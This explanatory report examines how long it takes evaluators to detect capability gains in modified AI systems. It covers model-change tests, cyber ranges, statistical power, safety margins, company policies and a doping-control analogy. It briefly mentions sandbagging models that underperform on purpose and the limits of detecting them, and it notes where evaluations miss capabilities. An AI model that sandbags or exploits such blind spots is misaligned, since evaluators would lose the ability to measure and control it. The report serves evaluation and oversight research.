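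There were also very few controls. If a method works on two sandbaggers out of two, its true failure rate could still be as high as 78%, because a method that fails that often has about a 5% chance of succeeding twice in a row. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than 10% of the time, researchers would need 29 successes in a row. Taylor and colleagues therefore give no detection rates. But once someone has built a larger collection of altered models, evaluators could test each new method on all of them before relying on it, instead of waiting for a real case to expose its faults.

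### Is it still the same model?

A stored baseline applies to a particular set of weights, but customers usually know a model only by its name. The company that runs it can change the model or its software without changing the name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives several reasons for such changes, including faster processing and defence against newly discovered ways of getting round a model's refusals. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, further reinforcement learning, distillation, edits to the company's standing instructions, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, as possible changes. Evaluators who don't notice a change may attribute its effect to whatever they are testing.

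Auditors can check a company's model by comparing its output with that of a reference copy. Language models choose words partly at random, so two copies of the same model often give different answers, and the comparison has to be statistical. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats it as a two-sample problem. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the reference copy and the company's service, with the same settings, and tests whether both sets could have come from one distribution.

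The test measures how similar the answers are. A simple measure, the Hamming kernel, counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. The auditor works out the average similarity between pairs of reference answers (A), between pairs of answers from the service (B), and between answers from different sources (C), and combines them:

squared discrepancy = A + B − 2C

If the two sources are the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If A is 0.40, B is 0.42 and C is only 0.35, the result is 0.12. To judge whether chance could explain a result that large, the auditor can pool the answers, repeatedly split them at random into two groups and redo the calculation for each split. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a result of at least 0.12, the auditor concludes that the service is running something different.

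Another method, the rank-based uniformity test, needs only one answer per prompt from the service. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor compares that answer with typically 100 from a reference copy on the auditor's own computer, ranking the service's choices by the probability the reference copy assigns them. If the models are identical, the ranks should be evenly spread, and a cluster at one end suggests a change. For 50 prompts, the auditor needs 50 answers from the service and about 5,000 from the reference copy. *DiFR* instead uses the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, for both the service and the reference copy, so the auditor can compare individual outputs more directly.

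A local reference copy requires published weights. For a closed model, the auditor can instead save some of the service's output and compare later output with it to see whether the model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* takes this approach. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every possible token a probability, and some services report the logarithms of these probabilities. The reported values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the method avoids constant false alarms by looking for a shift larger than the normal variation. It can be very cheap. In controlled experiments, one token of input and one of output were enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. Toolformer's fine-tuning, by comparison, took 2,000 steps.

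However, only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace with more than 500 models, returned these numbers on request. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* deals with services that return only text. It looks at the first token of each reply, because every later token depends on the ones before it. Its experiments covered fine-tuning and other realistic changes of various sizes, as well as commercial services. How hard a change is to detect depends on its size, so a single error rate for all changes would mean little.

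Error rates still determine how an evaluator can use such a test. Suppose an evaluator checks a service every hour and 1% of the checks give a false alarm. That produces about 88 false alarms a year. If the evaluator repeats the check after each alarm and acts only when both agree, the number falls to about one a year, provided the errors are independent. If each check has an even chance of catching a real change, requiring this confirmation raises the average wait from two hours to four. The assumption of independence is weak, because a change that doesn't affect the chosen prompts will escape every check.

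A test of this kind can raise an alarm within hours, while capability evaluations take weeks or months, but the alarm shows only that something has changed. New hardware may set it off, and so may fine-tuning that makes the model better at hacking. The evaluator then reruns a small part of the stored baseline and compares the results task by task to see whether the old scores still apply. These tests won't detect a better scaffold built by a customer, because the scaffold doesn't change the company's model.

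## How far do tests built in advance shorten the lag?

Rerunning part of a stored baseline is quick only while the old tasks are still hard enough. If a modified system solves all of them, evaluators have to make new ones, which can take months. A pre-built test is a set of tasks that evaluators made and checked before the modification appeared, so they can start work on the day they get access to the modified system.

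### What evaluators can prepare

Many of the tasks should be beyond current systems, because a task that a system always solves can't show improvement. METR reports that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A better scaffold could have raised its score only on the last two groups.

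A task that no system has solved may be faulty. In its January 2026 revision, METR removed or redefined 55 of its original 170 tasks, about a third. METR says these tasks generally had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. It had already used them to calculate its published time horizons.

Tasks also have to stay out of training data. Even unpublished tasks can end up there, because every run sends their text to the company operating the model. When METR tests a model with published weights on its private tasks, it looks for a hosting company that keeps no data from the runs.

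Evaluators can also prepare the software in advance. Inspect, AISI's open-source program for running evaluations, lets them write the tasks and scoring once and then attach different models and scaffolds. McFadyen and colleagues used it to run all their main tests with a single scaffold, which a team could replace without changing the rest. METR now uses Inspect as well, so a scaffold written for one organization's tests should need little adaptation for the other's.

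Automatic scoring makes large comparisons practical. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on 398 tasks, five times under each of two feedback conditions, for a total of 23,880 runs. For FrontierMath, a program executed the model's code and compared the output with a reference solution. The software tasks came with their own tests. No simple program can mark a medical conversation or a specialist's written answer, so another language model graded those.

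Evaluators must also decide in advance what counts as success. McFadyen and colleagues normally gave a run credit if any of its answers was correct. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A scaffold that encourages repeated attempts could therefore look much better when any correct answer counts than when only the first or last one does.

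The researchers counted a model as able to do a task only if it succeeded in at least two of the five runs. A model that solves a task by luck 5% of the time has a 23% chance of at least one success in five runs, but only about a 2% chance of two or more. Requiring two successes avoids many false discoveries, but it sometimes misses an ability that the model shows only rarely.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

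Most hacking exercises test one skill at a time, but a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps across several computers. To test whether an AI system can do the same, AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that represents a small company with weak defences. Its 32 steps run from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish them. Evaluators can count completed steps to see progress before any system reaches the end.

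AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that this model was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model finished in 6 of 10 runs. This version was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 runs.

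Some people thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 at hacking because they had looked at results from the earlier of its two checkpoints. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Anthropic gave the stronger checkpoint to the participants in Project Glasswing, its restricted release of the model.

AISI got access to the newer checkpoint only after publishing its April results. If Glasswing participants had that checkpoint from 7 April, when Anthropic announced the model, the detection lag was between three and a half and eight weeks. None of that time went into building the test, The Last Ones, which was ready throughout, but having a test ready can't shorten the wait for access.

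### Was the newer checkpoint better?

A rise from 3 successes to 6 looks like a large improvement, but ten runs of each version are too few to establish one. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of such a difference arising by chance. Together, the two checkpoints had 9 successes in 20 runs. If the version made no difference, those nine successes would be distributed at random between the two groups of ten. The newer checkpoint would then get six or more of them about 18.5% of the time. Counting equally uneven results in the other direction doubles this:

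p ≈ 2 × 0.185 ≈ 0.37

Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05. Because the earlier checkpoint had three successes, the newer one would have needed nine out of ten to meet that standard.

Suppose that the true success rates really were 30% and 60%. Ten runs of each would then produce a statistically significant difference only about 12% of the time. For an 80% chance, the usual target, a standard approximation gives the number of runs needed for each version:

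n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.45 × 0.55) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4)]² / (0.6 − 0.3)² ≈ 42

Here 0.45 is the average of the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. A correction that brings the approximation closer to Fisher's test raises the number of runs required for each version from 42 to about 49. At up to 100 million tokens per run, 42 runs of each version could use 8.4 billion tokens in total. Detecting smaller improvements takes more runs. A rise from 30% to 50% requires 93 runs of each version, and a rise from 30% to 40% requires 356.

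Taken alone, the headline result from The Last Ones is compatible with no change, but other results make a real improvement more likely. The newer checkpoint also did better on Cooling Tower, though a change from 0 in 10 to 3 in 10 would give a p-value of 0.21. Epoch AI considers the newer version much stronger. Evaluators could also compare the average number of steps completed, which uses information from the runs that didn't finish.

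A pre-built range therefore shortens the time to a first result more than the time to a reliable one. This matters most when a modification has a modest effect. Ten runs are enough to detect a new scaffold that takes a system from never finishing to finishing most of the time, but an institute that stops after ten runs will probably miss one that raises the completion rate by ten percentage points.

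The runs must also be independent. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model building on the progress another model had already made against a target, which saved time and money. Evaluators who reuse a range have to restore it completely between runs, or one system's success may partly depend on another's earlier work.

### When the tasks become too easy

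AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. It then built harder ones, including Zero Energy, which represents the network of a fictional research company. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for attackers to find, and it follows many recommended security practices. AISI worked on it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

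The range took five months to build, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in mid-November, before OpenAI released it. Constantin reports that the model solved the range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The evaluators had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results do not show what ordinary customers can do.

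AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and three months after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If work on Zero Energy started after the April results, the range can't have been ready before September, when GPT-6 Astra was already coming out. AISI started building early, but the test was ready only at about the time it was needed. By then, OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the highest level on its own scale of cyber risk. Constantin reports that AISI considered its results consistent with that rating.

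Zero Energy was too hard for one generation of models and too easy for the next. A scaffold that made GPT-5.6 Sol slightly better might still have left it with no successes, and no scaffold can improve on 12 out of 12. Time and cost can still show a difference after the success rate reaches its maximum, so evaluators could use them to compare scaffolds. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

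AISI has also run out of difficult tasks in its collection of shorter hacking exercises. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate their time horizons.

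AISI therefore keeps the low limit and a simple scaffold when it measures trends. AISI acknowledges that both choices understate what the models can do, but they keep new results comparable with old ones. They also make the test less useful for detecting modifications, because a scaffold that works by using more tokens may show little of its effect under a limit of 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets. Results at the low end could then be compared with those of earlier models, and results at the high end would show what an attacker with more money could achieve.

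METR's tasks have a similar ceiling. METR estimates a system's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates task length to the chance of success, then finding the length at which that chance is 50%. If a system solves nearly every task, there are few failures in the data, so the estimate depends more on assumptions about the curve. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

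Even a technical correction can change a test's results. METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical method for restraining extreme estimates. The fix lowered time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those for earlier models. An evaluator who compared a new scaffold's corrected result with an uncorrected earlier figure could have missed a real gain of that size.

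Adding more long tasks helps make estimates more precise. After METR added some in its January revision, the top of the 95% range for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. METR calls the remaining uncertainty very wide and is working on further tasks.

Leaks can also make a test less useful. If a fine-tuned model has seen the tasks during its extra training, its score rises even though its general ability may not have, and evaluators may report a dangerous modification where there is none. Leaks are difficult to confirm afterwards, as Palisade found with InterCode-CTF. Private tasks reduce this risk, but evaluators have to find any faults themselves because outsiders can't inspect the tasks. An institute could hold some tasks back and use them only to check suspiciously high scores.

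### Competitions to find better scaffolds

Even with the tasks ready, evaluators still need a good scaffold. Palisade Research has tried to get one from outsiders by offering elicitation bounties, which are prizes for the people who get the best performance from an AI system. Petrov and Volkov describe two hacking competitions that Palisade held with the training company Hack The Box in March 2025.

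In the first competition, AI agents and human teams had 48 hours to solve 20 challenges, with $7,500 in prizes. Of the 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. Palisade set the difficulty so that its older agent, React&Plan, would solve about half. React&Plan solved 14, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The best agent ranked 20th, in the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of those that solved at least one challenge.

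The agents that tied on 19 took very different amounts of work to prepare. The team behind CAI, the highest-ranked agent, spent about 500 hours on its scaffold. Another participant spent 17 hours adapting existing scaffolds and adjusting the prompts, mostly to stop the model from guessing flags and to make it inspect each challenge before choosing a strategy. Palisade itself entered Claude Code with a prompt for hacking competitions. The challenges were too easy to show whether the hundreds of extra hours spent on CAI had made it more capable.

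A week later, the AI agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a much larger competition with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered human teams. CAI solved 20. Palisade's Claude Code agent, which had solved 19 out of 20 challenges the week before, solved 5, and Palisade's other two agents solved 3 and 2. They solved so few because their scaffolds were not designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required.

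The missing connection probably doesn't explain all of that drop. If two-thirds of the challenges needed external machines, about 21 did not, and Claude Code solved at most five of those. The others may have been harder or needed other changes to the scaffold. The competition exposed the poor scaffolds within days, but without CAI's entry, Palisade might have concluded that AI agents could solve only a handful of these challenges.

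Competitions also provide human baselines at little extra cost. Hack The Box records how long participants take from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. Using these times, Petrov and Volkov estimated that AI agents could solve challenges that took a typical participant about an hour. Participants ranged from beginners to professionals, so their times are a looser standard than METR's timings of paid experts.

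A competition's main advantage is that it can reveal scaffolds people have built privately. An institute working alone might not learn of such a scaffold until its makers published it. But the makers have to want to take part. Palisade invited nine startups that work on AI hacking and none accepted, although CAI's developers came forward on their own. Petrov and Volkov suggest that the nine startups already had customers and did not need to prove themselves in public. Criminals have even better reasons to stay away, so a competition gives at best a partial view of what people can do.

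These competitions measured whole systems, and teams could choose both the model and the scaffold. The results can therefore show that an ability exists, but not which modification produced it. To find out, an organiser could require every team to use the same model and then run the winning scaffold on a stored set of tasks.

Evaluators can also have AI systems search for better scaffolds, as in the *AI4AI at Test-Time* experiment. The best scaffolds in that experiment exploited patterns in the benchmark, so evaluators need to test the scaffolds on separate tasks that the searching model never sees.

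### Other skills and the missing upper bound

A pre-built test measures only the skill its makers had in mind, and sometimes it fails to measure even that. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections of Cooling Tower on ordinary computers, though a newer checkpoint later completed the test. The earlier result therefore didn't show whether the model could attack industrial equipment, and AISI warned readers not to treat the failure as evidence that it couldn't. A modification that helped only with industrial systems would not have changed the score.

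The same is true of stealth. Zero Energy ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for the intruder. A scaffold that helped an agent avoid detection by a security team might be the most dangerous modification for a well-defended company, but it would not raise a score that was already 12 out of 12. Both AISI and RAND want future tests to include active defenders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways in which the range was easier than a real network. An important Windows protection was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and a mistake in the router's settings let the model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

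Failure on a well-made test is also hard to interpret. If a system fails ten runs out of ten, its true success rate is probably below 26%, since a system with that rate would fail all ten about 5% of the time. But this limit applies only to the scaffold, token budget and prompts that the evaluators used. More runs would make the estimate for that set-up more precise, but they wouldn't show how well the system would do with a better one.

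Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations based on observed behaviour can never establish an upper bound on capability. A success proves that the system can do at least that much, but after a failure, nobody has a principled way to tell whether the evaluators got the system's best performance. A system that fails a complex task may already have most of the necessary skills and learn the rest from information it finds while working. AISI treats its Zero Energy results as minimum capabilities, even though the models passed every completed run.

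For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that a weaker conclusion could be enough, because evaluators only need to find everything an attacker could get from a system, not everything it can do. Evaluators could have an advantage over attackers if only they can fine-tune the model and use versions without safeguards. The advantage largely disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights. It is also smaller against a government with skilled staff and a large budget than against an amateur.

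This makes a pre-built test more informative about some attackers than others. If several competent teams have tried the available scaffolds with generous token budgets and still failed, an amateur with the same tools will probably fail too. That argument weakens as soon as a new tool appears, and evaluators must then rerun the test. Barnett and Thiergart thought that future systems might depend less on special scaffolds, which would make such estimates more reliable, but they considered this very uncertain. So far, the evidence from coding supports that possibility, but the hacking results with larger budgets do not.

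An AI system acting on its own poses a harder problem, because it might use abilities that no human evaluator had brought out. Evaluators can't use fine-tuning to reveal skill at an undiscovered kind of attack, because nobody can supply the worked examples. Barnett and Thiergart also consider a language model trained partly on genomic data, which might notice biological threats that experts had overlooked. Evaluators could not have built a test for such a threat in advance, so the detection lag would last until somebody thought to look for the threat.

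## What protects against capabilities not yet detected?

Developers can allow for abilities their tests have missed by starting protective measures at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous. The gap between the two levels is the safety margin, which Davidson and colleagues call a safety buffer. It should be at least as wide as the improvement modifications could bring before the next test. A model that tests below the margin should then stay below the dangerous level even if somebody builds a better scaffold the next day. If the model tests inside the margin, the protections will already be in place by then.

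### How wide should the margin be?

The compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an enhancement as a multiple of training compute, gives one way to calculate the width. Suppose a company decides that a model would be dangerous if it could hack as well as an unenhanced model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The company expects the best enhancement that appears before the next test to have a gain of 5. It should start protecting models at this level:

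6 × 10²⁵ / 5 = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would look safe in a test, because that is only a third of the training compute at which models become dangerous. With the enhancement, it would perform like a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, well past the dangerous level, so the company has to protect it from the start. If the expected gain were 20-fold, which Toolformer exceeded on some benchmarks, protection would have to begin at 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

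Evaluators see scores, so the company also has to turn the gain into points on a test. Suppose that ten times more training compute raises the success rate on its hacking tasks by 20 percentage points, and that it considers a rate of 60% dangerous:

margin in points = 20 × log₁₀(gain)

The margin is 14 points for a gain of 5, so protection would start at a success rate of 46%. For a gain of 20, the margin is 26 points and protection would start at 34%. These figures assume a steady relation between compute and scores, the same assumption that led to some implausible gains in the survey.

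The margin also has to be wider the longer the company waits before testing again. If enhancements together multiply a model's effective training compute by a factor a each year, the margin for an interval of T months has to be a^(T/12). With a = 9, a company that tests every six months needs a margin of 3, and one that tests every three months needs about 1.7. Halving the interval reduces the margin to its square root. Real enhancements arrive less evenly than this formula assumes, and one good scaffold may bring a year's expected gain in a day.

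People can also combine enhancements. A fivefold gain and a fourfold gain would multiply to a twentyfold gain if neither affected the other. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is usually smaller when both enhancements help with the same task, but they found too few studies to estimate how much smaller.

Developers can also apply a margin without this arithmetic by lowering the pass mark. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic did this in 2023 by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as reached if the model passed at least half of the tasks. A model that solved half the tasks 10% of the time, and never solved the others, would have reached the threshold with an average success rate of only 5%.

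With a wide margin, the company will restrict some models that are not dangerous and hinder people with legitimate uses, such as security researchers. Davidson and colleagues think a company can use a smaller margin if it watches how customers use its model and can stop a risky enhancement, for example by switching off a feature or limiting how often a customer may call the model.

### Can anyone forecast the gain?

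The expected gain has to be estimated, and there is no good forecast of it. Eli and Joel, as part of risk assessment work at SaferAI, extended Davidson and colleagues' survey to estimate how fast gains grow over time. They call their estimates very rough and admit to a lot of guesswork. Their main conclusion is that the existing data are insufficient. They want experiments that measure how well enhancements combine, and that measure gains on tests of dangerous abilities instead of averages over ordinary tasks.

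Davidson and colleagues suggest that majority voting and choosing the best of many answers may be one-time gains, since there may not be a much better way to pick an answer. They see more room for improvement in tools, prompts, scaffolds and training data. Larger models also tend to gain more from an enhancement than small ones, so a margin based on past models may be too small for the next one.

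In more recent coding experiments, by contrast, elaborate scaffolds added little to strong models. But longer runs still raised scores considerably in hacking tests. A single margin for every capability would therefore probably be too wide for some and too narrow for others.

A company has to guess how much later enhancements will improve its model, whether or not it sets a margin. Setting no margin assumes a gain of 1, and most of the enhancements in the survey had gains above 5. A margin based on guesses can still hold back a harmless model or leave a dangerous one unprotected. But if the company publishes its rough figure with its reasons, outsiders can at least correct it when a new scaffold does better than expected.

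### What the companies promise

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, called for a buffer of 6× in effective compute, a measure that combines larger training runs with better algorithms. For example, using three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient gives nine times the effective compute. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company removed the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence.

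The same revision scheduled full testing for every 4× increase in effective compute or every six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, up from three months. Under this schedule, even a correctly measured 6× buffer would have left little room for unforeseen enhancements, because larger training runs and better algorithms could use up a factor of 4 before the next test and leave only a factor of 1.5.

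In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the buffer. Some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that there was a low risk it had seriously underestimated its models. But if a test score is too low, better elicitation uses up part of the buffer, so the buffer protects less than its stated size.

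In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the compute trigger and the count of accumulated enhancements. The company now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of all its publicly available models and some internal ones. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on.

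OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no numerical margin either, but it is more specific about elicitation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to a margin in the sense used here. The company sets an alert threshold for its tests, which a model should reach before it reaches the critical capability level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for one critical level of hacking ability, and Google prepared a response although it judged that the model was still below that level.

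| Company | Elicitation effort | Allowance for later enhancements | When it looks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | "Significant effort" to investigate risks, with no set method | No numerical margin | A Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when a model is significantly more capable or risky than earlier ones |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | The best available scaffolds, the strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses | Treats results as a lower bound, with no numerical margin | Before major releases, after significant changes in deployment, and as needed when elicitation improves |
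| Google DeepMind (2025) | Scaffolds and other aids that people are likely to use with the model | Alert thresholds below the critical levels | More often if progress makes the buffer too small |

These rules work better for new models than for old models that somebody has improved. Anthropic does extra analyses only when it releases or internally uses a more capable model, so an outsider's new scaffold would normally not be covered until the next Risk Report. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a scaffold that appears just after that date could go unreported for about seven months. Even then, Anthropic has to present evaluation results for each model but does not promise to rerun the evaluations.

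OpenAI's list of occasions for testing includes new features, opening a model to fine-tuning, and updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The last is partly circular, because the company needs some kind of test to discover the increase. For scaffolds that other people build, OpenAI promises to follow developments in elicitation and reassess its evaluations as needed, but it sets no deadline for doing so.

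OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for hacking. After more evaluations, it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some work after the first finding, and that much of its research on Astra and hacking was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI therefore acted more than three weeks earlier than it would have if it had waited for confirmation. This kind of margin needs no estimate of future gains, but it helps only when existing tests already show that a model is close to the level.

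Outsiders have trouble checking any of these promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

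All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them, and most companies wrote only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins, but a company can't add a margin to a threshold it hasn't defined precisely. Vague commitments are also hard to violate, which weakens California's power to fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

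The assessment measured companies' written policies, not what they did. Its criteria follow an earlier proposal by a group that included three of the same researchers. The assessment came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the 34% does not describe the current version.

### Fewer tests or better ones?

Anthropic cited its experience with a three-month testing schedule when it extended the interval between tests to six months. It found that the shorter interval led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. In one round the teams finished three days late, and Anthropic says the delay let them improve their elicitation.

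A simple calculation shows when that trade is worth making. Suppose that modifications appear at random times, that rounds of testing are T months apart, and that each round has a probability p of detecting a given modification. The average lag is half an interval's wait for the next round, plus one full interval for every round that misses:

average lag = T/2 + T × (1/p − 1) = T × (1/p − 1/2)

Quarterly rounds that each detect half of the modifications present have an average detection lag of 4.5 months. Six-monthly rounds have the same lag if they detect 80%, and a lag of about 3.7 months if they detect 90%. But if quarterly rounds detect more than two-thirds, six-monthly rounds have a longer average lag even if they detect every modification present.

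The formula treats each round as an independent chance to find a capability, so it favours frequent testing. But a team that uses the same inadequate scaffold every quarter may miss the same capability every time, and then only better elicitation helps. Anthropic's argument is therefore sound for hurried tests that leave out basic techniques, as some of its own did. Its example supports the new schedule less well, because three extra days were enough to improve that round and Anthropic added three months.

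A company can also combine fast and slow evaluations. OpenAI runs automated evaluations that can keep up with frequent releases, and adds slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, when it needs stronger evidence. A company could repeat the automated tests whenever a promising scaffold appears and run the slower studies on a fixed schedule. The automated tests still need a good scaffold, because repeating them with a weak one will produce the same low score.

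### European rules for modified models

A company's promises cover its own models. Under the European Union's AI Act, somebody who modifies another company's general-purpose model can take on legal duties as its provider. The rough test, in guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into training the original model.

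Hardly any of the enhancements described so far would come near that threshold. Toolformer's fine-tuning took about 10¹⁹ operations, and a third of its original training compute is 5 × 10²¹, so its developers could have repeated the fine-tuning nearly 500 times without reaching the threshold. Of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed, Minerva's fine-tuning on scientific papers used the most compute relative to the original training, about 10%. Fine-tuning a small model on a stronger model's explanations used about 2.5% and brought a gain of roughly 10.

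Regulators could lower the threshold to 0.01%. That would cover Toolformer, but also a hospital that adapts a model to read radiological images. And no threshold for training compute can cover a prompt or a scaffold, because neither involves any training. The Commission's rule determines who has legal duties, and a high threshold spares small companies that adapt models for ordinary purposes, but the rule is of little use for finding dangerous modifications.

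The EU's Code of Practice deals with re-evaluation more directly. It applies to developers who sign it and whose models could pose what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risks. Signing is one way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, according to Stelling and colleagues. Signatories have to allow a safety margin for improvements after the assessment and for weak elicitation. They also have to update their report to the EU's AI Office when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more computing power during use.

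Signatories must update the report for their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip an update if the model's capabilities have not changed. That exception is safe only if the developer would know about a change. An unpublished scaffold built by someone else can make the model more capable without changing its weights, so the developer may honestly report that nothing has changed.

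In May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Models that nobody can recall

A company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so the margin has to cover every enhancement for as long as people use the model. At the ninefold yearly growth assumed earlier, two years of enhancements would require a margin of 81, compared with 3 for a model that its developer retests after six months.

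Before releasing a model, a developer can replace some of this guesswork with an experiment by trying to make the most harmful modification itself. OpenAI includes fine-tuning for this purpose in its framework for models whose weights it plans to publish. It ran such a study in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models.

OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave the model a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. For hacking, they trained it in a coding environment to solve capture-the-flag exercises. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High level in both fields. In biology, the fine-tuned model was at most slightly more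 capable than other open-weight models. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish the weights.

This kind of fine-tuning had no detection lag for the public, because the result existed before anyone outside the company could train the model. The developer is also well placed to do the work, because it has more computing power and training experience than most attackers.

The estimate is a worst case only for the methods of mid-2025. Under OpenAI's own framework, any single round of elicitation gives a lower bound, and later scaffolds or training methods could get more out of the same weights. The comparison with other open-weight models also measures only how much one release adds to what people can already download, and a series of small additions can add up to a large one. Because anyone can download gpt-oss, evaluators can repeat the tests with newer methods. If they found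 a dangerous capability, they could warn people and help them strengthen their defences, but the copies already downloaded would stay in circulation.

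## How has doping control shortened its own lag?

In doping control, it is established practice to repeat old tests with newer methods, as evaluators could do with gpt-oss. Anti-doping organisations keep athletes' samples for years and retest some, because athletes can use certain drugs long before any laboratory can detect them. The lag in sport runs from when athletes can get a drug to when a laboratory can detect it.

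The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets the rules for doping control. Đerek, Radišić Biljak and colleagues (2024), in *Laboratory medicine and sports*, trace its founding in 1999 to the Festina affair, a series of scandals in professional cycling during and after the 1998 Tour de France. WADA updates its list of prohibited substances and methods every year. Only the 30 or so laboratories it has accredited may analyse athletes' samples, and they must follow its standards for deciding whether a substance is present.

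### How a laboratory identifies a drug

To look for a steroid or a stimulant, a laboratory usually begins with chromatography. It sends the sample through a narrow column, which different substances take different times to pass through. A mass spectrometer then gives the molecules an electric charge, measures their mass, breaks them up and measures the pieces. The laboratory compares the time and the masses with those of a pure sample of the drug. If this first test suggests a prohibited drug, a second test must confirm it.

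*Investigation of Equine In Vivo and In Vitro Derived Metabolites* (Broberg, Knych and colleagues, 2021) gives the measurements for one such drug, ACP-105. It is a selective androgen receptor modulator (SARM), a type of drug that builds muscle much as steroids do. In the researchers' instrument, the pure drug came out of the column after 11.59 minutes with a mass of 291.1262 units. Its fragments included one of 273.1149 units, which is the drug minus a water molecule, and one of 233.0845. To identify a substance even tentatively, the researchers required its mass to be within five parts per million of the calculated value, or about 0.0015 units for ACP-105.

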